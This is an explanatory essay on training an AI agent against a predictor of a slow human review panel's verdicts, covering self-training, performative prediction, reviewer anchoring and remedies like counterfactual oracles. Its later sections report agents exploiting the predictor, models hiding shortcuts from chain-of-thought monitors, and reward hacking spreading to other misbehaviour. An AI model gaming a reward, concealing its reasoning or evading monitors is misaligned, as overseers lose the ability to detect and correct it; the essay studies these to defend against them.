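Training the predictor on its own forecasts adds no information about the overseer's judgments, though the operator has 1,000 forecasts and receives only about ten verdicts a day. If the operator uses the forecasts as probabilities, a case with a 20% chance of an objection gets a label of 20%. The error is already as small as it can be, so training does not change the forecast. If the operator rounds the forecast to "approval", training pushes it towards zero, and the predictor becomes more confident even though 20 of 100 such cases would have drawn an objection.

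Under full reporting, the chance of an objection rises to 75% for a case still pending after 30 days, so a 75% label adds information that the original forecast lacked. Gaikwad shows that such labels can help a learner if they are calibrated. If they are wrong by an average of 5 percentage points, the learner's estimate of its squared error can be off by up to 0.10. That is large compared with the squared error of 0.16 that the operator would get by always predicting 20%.

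Training on a model's own answers can nevertheless work surprisingly well. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, trained a language model on maths problems and treated the most common of its 16 answers to each problem as correct. They also found, across five models, that a batch of these labels would on average change the model in the same direction as the true answers would, because errors on different problems mostly cancelled out.

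Flipping 30% of the true labels at random left the direction intact, though the formula implies that the change is only 1 − 2 × 0.3 = 40% as large. Flipping the same share by a rule that applied to every problem destroyed the direction. Whether the errors have a common cause therefore matters more than how many there are. Training on the true answers still gave better final results.

An oversight predictor's errors often have a common cause. If the panel starts objecting to restoring any account with an earlier warning, a predictor trained on the old rule will wrongly label all such cases as approvals. More of these labels would only reinforce the error. The same happens if a predictor underestimates how many objections arrive late.

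Longer training can also turn an early gain into a loss. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), all but one of the models showed failures after prolonged training on their own majority answers or confidence. On science questions, one model's agreement with itself rose sharply while its performance got worse. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) found that obtaining true labels, mostly for cases the model had labelled wrongly, substantially reduced such failures. An operator cannot use that idealized strategy, because it relies on the true answers to choose which cases to label.

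In *Why Self-Training Helps and Hurts*, Wu, Yang and Sun (2026) explain the pattern with a linear model trained once on noisy labels and then repeatedly on new cases labelled only by the previous version. Each round removes some of the noise inherited from the original labels, but also some of the signal. In one example computed from their formulas, the error falls from 4.1 to 1.1 after three rounds, then rises to 3.1 after ten and eventually to 25, the error of a model that has learned nothing. (The example has twice as many features as cases, a noise variance of 4 and a signal of size 1 along a direction with variance 25.) An operator that retrained weekly on only its own labels would complete ten rounds in about the time an average objection takes to arrive, ten weeks.

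The most relevant practical evidence comes from lending, where labels are missing for rejected applicants. Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024), in *Fighting Sampling Bias*, had data from a lender that had approved some loans at random, so they could test models on applicants of every kind. They compared ways to fill in the missing labels:

| Training data | Ranking score (higher is better) | Squared error | Default rate among accepted applicants |
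|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted applicants only | 0.798 | 0.182 | 23.9% |
| Rejected applicants added, all labelled as defaulters | 0.668 | 0.235 | 31.4% |
| Rejected applicants added, labelled by the model | 0.803 | 0.183 | 24.6% |
| Selected rejected applicants added, labelled by a separate model | 0.817 | 0.176 | 22.1% |

Adding the model's own labels for rejected applicants slightly improved the ranking but made the other two measures slightly worse. The method in the last row did better on all three, and most of its gain came from filtering which applicants to add. Kozodoi and colleagues still conclude that filling in missing labels has only modest potential, and that better evaluation is a more promising way to improve lending decisions.

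A provisional prediction should therefore not become a training label by default. The operator should store it separately from the verdict so that the two can't be confused, and leave never-reviewed cases out of the training data. It can include pending cases, using probabilities that account for how long they have waited. If the operator tries training on the predictor's own labels, it should add only a filtered selection, go back to real verdicts at each retraining, and keep the new version only if it does better than the old one on random audits that the new version has not seen.

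## When acting on a prediction changes the verdict

A random audit tests a predictor fairly only if its forecasts don't influence the audited verdicts, which is hard to guarantee once the operator acts on them. A reviewer who sees a forecast may lean towards it, and if an account stays suspended, nobody can observe whether restoring it would have done harm. If the operator also trains the agent to earn favourable forecasts, the agent may learn to make decisions that the predictor gets wrong, or stop writing down the doubts that used to reveal bad decisions. These problems can also occur when verdicts arrive quickly, but when verdicts are slow they can go unnoticed for months.

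### Forecasts that influence their own outcome

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction *performative* if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. In the paper's example, a bank judges that an applicant is likely to default and charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) points out that a prediction can also make itself less likely to come true.

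The agent's decisions can change the panel's verdict even if the panel never sees a forecast. Suppose the predictor gives a 90% chance that the panel would object to restoring an account, so the agent keeps it suspended. The suspension prevents the account's owner from making two months of harmless posts, which might have led the panel to approve the restoration.

Ordinary machine learning assumes that cases and outcomes come from one fixed distribution. Perdomo and colleagues let the distribution depend on the predictor in use. If θ is the predictor and D(θ) the data that result from using it, its *performative risk* PR(θ) is its average loss on D(θ). This leads to two different definitions of success:

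- A predictor is *performatively stable* if no other predictor would have a lower loss on the data that this one produces. Retraining on those data returns the same predictor.
- A predictor is *performatively optimal* if it has the lowest performative risk, with each candidate judged on the data that it would itself produce.

Their coin-tossing example shows the difference, and it also applies to the panel. Suppose the panel would object to 70% of decisions of some type if it saw no forecast, and its objection rate rises by 2 percentage points for every 10 points the forecast is above 50%.

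| Forecast | Objection rate it produces | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 70%, the panel's own view | 74% | 0.194 |
| 75%, stable | 75% | 0.188 |
| 83%, optimal | 77% | 0.183 |

The honest forecast has the largest error of the three. The optimal forecast overstates the chance of an objection because this makes the verdicts more one-sided and therefore easier to predict. Retraining leads to the stable forecast. A forecast of 70% produces an objection rate of 74%, so the next version forecasts 74%, which produces a rate of 74.8%, and so on. If the operator waits 180 days for each round of verdicts, three rounds take a year and a half.

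The stable forecast is also perfectly calibrated, so checking calibration on these verdicts would not reveal a problem. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) describes a stable predictor as one that still looks optimal when judged on the data it produces. In medicine, *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2023) shows that a model can harm a group of patients and still appear accurate after their outcomes worsen.

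*Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) proves with a simple example that a stable predictor can be the worst one available. In a version with numbers filled in, the predictor is a single number θ between −1 and 1, using it produces the data *z* = 1.5θ, and its loss is θ² − θ*z*. At θ = 1, the data are 1.5 and the loss is −0.5. Retraining picks 0.75, which would lower the loss on those data to −0.56. But using 0.75 changes the data to 1.125, and the actual loss rises to −0.28. Each further round of retraining lowers the loss on the existing data but raises the actual loss, until θ settles at 0, where the actual loss is as high as it can be.

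Late verdicts complicate this further, because the verdicts that arrive today reflect forecasts by many earlier versions of the predictor. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) covers data that depend on the whole history of deployed models. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) proves that, with suitable normalisation or regularisation, even a small signal unaffected by the predictor can overcome strong feedback. This is a reason to keep some verdicts free of the predictor's influence, though a review panel's verdicts may not meet the theorem's conditions.

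### Reviewers who have seen the forecast

Machine advice can strongly influence human judgments. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) had 410 people label excerpts from community conversations by theme. Five people labelled each excerpt, and a theme counted if at least three chose it. These majority labels included 40% of GPT-4's proposed labels when annotators did not see the proposals, and 81% to 87% when they did, depending on how the proposals appeared on screen.

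When Schroeder and colleagues scored GPT-4 against labels from unassisted annotators, its average F1 score was 0.47. The same GPT-4 answers scored 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions. Agreement among annotators rose too. In 8% of cases without suggestions, all five annotators chose a label that GPT-4 had proposed. This rose to 38% when the interface highlighted the suggestions in advance. If two panels had seen the same forecast, an operator who used their agreement rate to estimate a predictor's best possible accuracy would therefore get too high a figure.

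These annotators were online workers doing a subjective task, but experts are also susceptible. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

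Other studies have found smaller effects. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, people interpreted X-ray images before and after seeing AI feedback. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right. When it was wrong, their accuracy fell by 4.8 points overall and by 9.6 among students. Advice can therefore improve decisions on balance and still make them a poor test of the adviser's accuracy.

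The predictor in the running example is wrong on 120 of every 1,000 decisions. Suppose panel members see its forecasts and change their minds in half of the cases where it would have been wrong. The effect on its measured performance is large:

| | Panel has not seen the forecasts | Panel has seen the forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Objection rate | 20% | 18% |
| Accuracy | 88% | 94% |
| Recall | 60% | 78% |
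| Precision | 75% | 88% |

The objection rate hardly changes, so an operator who watched only that rate would miss the effect. A better check is to hide the forecast in a random half of audits and compare the predictor's accuracy in the two halves. With 180 cases in each half, collected over 36 days, a difference of 6 points would be two standard errors. The operator would then wait up to another 180 days for nearly all the objections to arrive.

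### Training an agent to satisfy the predictor

A predictor that is accurate on ordinary decisions can be badly wrong on decisions that an agent chose because their forecasts were good. Suppose the agent drafts several ways to handle an account and picks the one with the lowest predicted chance of an objection. For 99% of drafts, the predicted chance is exactly right, and these chances are spread evenly between 0% and 40%. The predictor gives the other 1% a 0% chance of an objection, but the panel would object to 80% of them.

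| Drafts to choose from | Predicted objection rate | Actual objection rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 21% |
| 6 | 5% | 10% |
| 30 | 1% | 22% |
| 100 | 0.1% | 51% |

Choosing among six drafts halves the objection rate. With 100 drafts, at least one is usually an exploit, and the agent always picks an exploit when there is one, because exploits have the best forecasts.

Researchers call this over-optimisation. The standard early measurement is in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, by Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022). They used a large model in place of human judges, trained smaller models to predict its scores, and then optimised a language model's answers against the smaller models. The predicted score kept rising, but the large model's score peaked and then fell. When they optimised by picking the answer with the highest predicted score from many, the gain in the large model's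 score followed *d*(α − β*d*), where *d* measures how far the answers had moved from the original model's and α and β are fitted constants. The gain peaks at *d* = α/(2β) and falls to zero at twice that distance.

The same pattern appears in more realistic training. In the shopping experiment by Liang and colleagues, customers' immediate ratings rose during training while their outcomes got worse. In 2025, Anthropic showed that models that learned to exploit flaws in the grading of its coding tasks also misbehaved on unrelated tasks. Golechha, Black and Bloom reproduced the exploitation with open models at the UK AI Security Institute, but found the wider misbehaviour only in some models and runs (*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*).

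Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, explains the incentive using an agent that is rewarded for completing a task and penalized if an imperfect monitor catches it breaking a rule. If breaking the rule earns 1 extra point and getting caught loses 4, breaking it raises the expected reward whenever the chance of detection is below 25%. More training can make the agent better at avoiding detection, and so less safe. Baum thinks better monitors help but don't solve the underlying problem.

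Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, covers a report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. But testers can count only the cheating they recognise, and the operator doesn't know the predictor's blind spots in advance.

Slow verdicts give an exploit time to spread, as they did with the unrecognised scam. Suppose the operator updates the agent every hour, with the predictor's forecasts as the reward, and the agent uses an exploit in a share *s* of its decisions. If the panel objects to every exploit it audits, the expected number of objections received by day *t* is

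10*s* × (*t* − 60(1 − e^(−*t*/60))).

The chance that at least one has arrived reaches 50% when this number is about 0.69.

| Share of decisions that use the exploit | Days until the first objection is as likely as not | Hourly updates by then | Decisions affected by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 121 | 2,900 | 120 |
| 1% | 31 | 750 | 310 |
| 10% | 9 | 220 | 940 |
| 50% | 4 | 100 | 2,100 |

An agent would probably use the exploit more often as training continues, because each update rewards it. The agent could go from rarely using the exploit to relying on it before the first objection arrives. That objection would also be easy to overlook, since the panel delivers about two other objections a day.

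### Penalties that hide the evidence

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and this text is often the best evidence of what they are doing. *CoT Monitoring*, published by OpenAI in March 2025, reports that a monitor that read a model's reasoning was much better at catching exploitation of coding tasks than one that saw only its actions and outputs. If developers penalise the model whenever its reasoning mentions a shortcut, it can avoid the penalty either by taking fewer shortcuts or by no longer mentioning them.

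Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to the model's written reasoning too. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes further details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and did not contribute to any production model. The 61% refers to how often the reasoning used terms related to shortcuts. Over the same period, features of the solutions that suggest shortcuts became 26% more common. In a comparable run without access to the reasoning, shortcut-related terms stayed about as common, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop.

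If the 26% increase reflects the number of shortcuts, the model went from 100 shortcuts, 11 silent, to 126, with 46 silent. A monitor that counted mentions would have reported a large improvement while silent shortcuts quadrupled. Google could see this because the solutions themselves contained signs of cheating. The agent's operator would have to compare the panel's objections with what the agent had written in each case. Fifty objections would be enough to notice a change as large as Google's, but the panel needs about 65 days to deliver them.

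The operator can cause the same problem without penalising the agent's reasoning directly. If the predictor reads the agent's case summaries and the operator rewards favourable forecasts, the agent earns a higher reward by leaving a doubt out of the summary. The policy of writing smoother summaries misled the first-look reviewer in the same way.

Google cites its accident as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Avoiding penalties removes the direct pressure, but the reasoning may still become less informative. Baum argues that training on rewards can favour motivated reasoning even if nobody grades the reasoning. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) studied two indirect measures at OpenAI, which were how well models solve problems without writing out their reasoning and how well they can control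 what they write. Better pretraining tends to raise the first measure, and reinforcement learning can raise the second. The researchers expect more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their reasoning, though they call both measures imperfect.

### Verdicts that the forecast cannot influence

One remedy is to train the predictor only on randomly chosen cases in which nobody saw or used its forecast. AI safety researchers call such a predictor a *counterfactual oracle*. It works like Christiano's counterfactual loop, except that the agent does not act on the forecast in every case. In the randomly selected 1%, neither the agent nor the panel sees the forecast, and the agent follows a default, such as keeping the account suspended until the panel rules on its proposal. When the verdict arrives, a simple program compares it with the stored forecast and updates the predictor. In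 the other 99%, the agent uses the forecast, but the predictor is not trained on what follows.

The predictor therefore learns what the panel would conclude if no forecast existed. In the earlier example this is 70%, rather than 75% or 83%. If ten cases a day wait an average of 20 days each, at 3 euros per case for each day of waiting, hiding the forecasts costs 600 euros a day. The default also affects the evidence, since the panel must judge a restoration that has not yet happened.

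In *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, Wei Dai lists several remaining problems. For example, the predictor may perform badly while it adjusts to a change, and training may produce a model with a goal other than forecasting the current case accurately. One commenter doubts that the labels can ever be fully independent of a predictor operating in the same world. Wei Dai replies that a model whose goal is accuracy and one whose goal is a good recorded score behave identically until the second finds a way to tamper with the score. Tests of behaviour alone would not tell them apart before that.

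Another comment points out that several counterfactual oracles can influence one another. Suppose three companies forecast the same panel's verdicts, and each hides its own forecast in a separately drawn 1% of cases. When one company hides its forecast, there is only a one in 10,000 chance that the other two have also hidden theirs. Each predictor would therefore almost always learn from verdicts that other companies' forecasts had influenced. The companies could avoid this by using the same random draw, so that they all hide their forecasts in the same cases.

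*Blind review* hides the forecast from the panel but not from the agent, so the agent can still act on it at once. This keeps the forecast from swaying the reviewers, but the agent's action can still change the evidence they see. Blind review takes almost no extra effort, so an operator should use it for every verdict that trains or tests the predictor.

If the panel finds forecasts useful, it can record its own judgment before seeing them. Yan (2026), in *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, tested this order with student teachers who had to choose a teaching plan and a reason for it. With misleading advice, 53.5% of answers were right when participants judged first and 37.3% when they saw the advice first. With good advice, the figures were 65.2% and 66.2%, which was not a statistically significant difference. Even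 when they judged first, participants changed a correct answer to a wrong one in 10.3% of cases with misleading advice. The operator should therefore use the judgment recorded before the forecast appears as the training label.

Reviewers who don't see the forecast for a case may still have picked up the predictor's tendencies from earlier cases. Vicente and Matute had found that people keep repeating a biased AI's mistakes after they stop seeing its recommendations. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* examines this effect and reports that warning people that the AI could be wrong reduced it. An operator could also set aside some reviewers who never see forecasts.

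Neither blind review nor a counterfactual oracle stops an agent from exploiting the predictor between verdicts. Updating the agent less often limits how much training can reinforce the exploitation. With weekly updates, an agent that uses an exploit in 1% of decisions would typically go through four updates before the first objection, instead of 750. If the share stayed at 1%, the agent would make the same number of bad decisions before that objection, but training would have fewer chances to increase the share. In the strictest version, the agent learns only from real outcomes. *FutureWorld* (2026), a training environment for models that forecast world events, stores each prediction and computes the reward only when the outcome is known. An agent trained this way on the panel's verdicts would learn from only about 3,650 decisions a year.

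The operator can also hold some verdicts back from all training and use them only for tests. Two of the ten daily audits would provide 730 such verdicts a year, including about 146 objections, enough to estimate recall with a standard error of 4 percentage points. But the predictor would lose a fifth of its training data. If the operator keeps choosing between versions by their scores on the same held-back cases, those scores will gradually become too optimistic. The held-back cases need to include recent decisions, because verdicts on older ones cannot reveal an exploit the agent has discovered since.
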